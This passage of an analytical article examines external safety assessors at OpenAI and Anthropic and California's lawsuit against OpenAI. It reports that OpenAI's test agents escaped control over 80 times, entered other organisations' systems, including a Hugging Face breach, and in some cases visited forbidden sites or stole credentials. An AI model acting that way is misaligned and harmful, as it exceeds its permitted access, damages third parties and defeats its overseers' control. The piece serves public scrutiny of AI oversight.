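Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, said the agreements were a retreat from Altman's pledge of employee-like access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Balesni described asking colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised that access, and wrote that "nobody had a good answer."

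OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. They therefore have a grievance, but they also know firsthand how the company handles such collaborations. thezvi worries that the dismissals, justified or not, will make other employees reluctant to talk to assessors.

Employees have some reason to be cautious about talking to Apollo, which can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks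 interviews matter because employees tell assessors what they're missing.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to Boise State Public Radio, it added that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI also says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

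Developers' security concerns about outside evaluators are legitimate. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for models that were already public, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, according to its *Updates*, but a laboratory could reasonably hesitate to copy unreleased weights to an outside group. This risk justifies making assessors use company computers. It is a much weaker reason for letting the company choose which employees they can interview, since an approved employee can leak a secret as easily as any other.

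According to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad*, Apollo has argued that independent assessment requires employee-level access, and it calls the pilot an "ambitious first step". Goodfire's independence is open to question. thezvi thinks its role looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it is still helping a client build better models.

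The most important gap is that, as thezvi observes, none of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if Apollo found that a model never tried to subvert its overseers, METR found no problems in the training run, and Transluce and Goodfire found nothing wrong, OpenAI's leadership could still have released the model without waiting for the SAG. The first phase would probably not reveal this.

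### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic acted on its own pledge a month earlier, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can assess the company's safety practices and risk management as well as its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This mandate covers procedure, so METR could in principle compare a release with the promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy and ask about any skipped steps.

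Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This differs from Apollo's approved list at OpenAI.

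NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

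These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The companies still choose who reviews them, so a developer that disliked METR's findings could invite someone else next year. Experts told Reuters that letting companies choose their reviewers was a weakness.

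Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators station permanent examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison weakened Anthropic's case, because banks get rotating teams of examiners backed by decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also work for the government and don't need the bank's invitation.

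The investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports Krell's point about numbers. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong or overconfident. A small team with employee-level access has far more to read and may have to rely on similar tools.

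METR had criticised Anthropic before it had this access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the dangers of automated AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and question wording, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

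METR was checking a written argument, not testing a model or auditing a procedure. Its reviewers could find a weak inference in the text without knowing whether Anthropic's decision-makers had noticed it too. The report also relied heavily on evidence that wasn't public, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. METR has since published reviews of two sections of the August Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November. The first came five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so that access probably contributed little to the review.

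### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the same day the company announced its four assessors. Bonta's office filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. No court has ruled on any of the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

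The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing amounted to a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Both claims use older, general laws, and neither is made directly under SB 53.

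OpenAI has published an account of the July breach and accepts that its models carried it out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office alleges that the breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The office also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped.

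The complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state. IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that visited a forbidden website and one that stole credentials might each count as one incident. The state says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents, so the public can't tell how many were serious.

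Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, including "self-serving blog posts", and a few dozen partly blacked-out messages about some of the incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He added that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Other companies having the same problem is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but not to the claim that it misled people about its own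 precautions.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations and held both named defendants liable, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by treating each person who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

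Of the checks described here, the suit could provide the closest examination of whether OpenAI followed its own procedure. The claim about misleading statements depends on whether what the company told the public about its controls matched what its staff did. A court can also compel documents and sworn testimony, which no voluntary assessor can. If the case gets that far, the state could ask whether anyone sent the July test to the SAG, what the group recommended and who made the decision. But it would be asking months or years after the harm, and a settlement could end the case before OpenAI had to answer in public.
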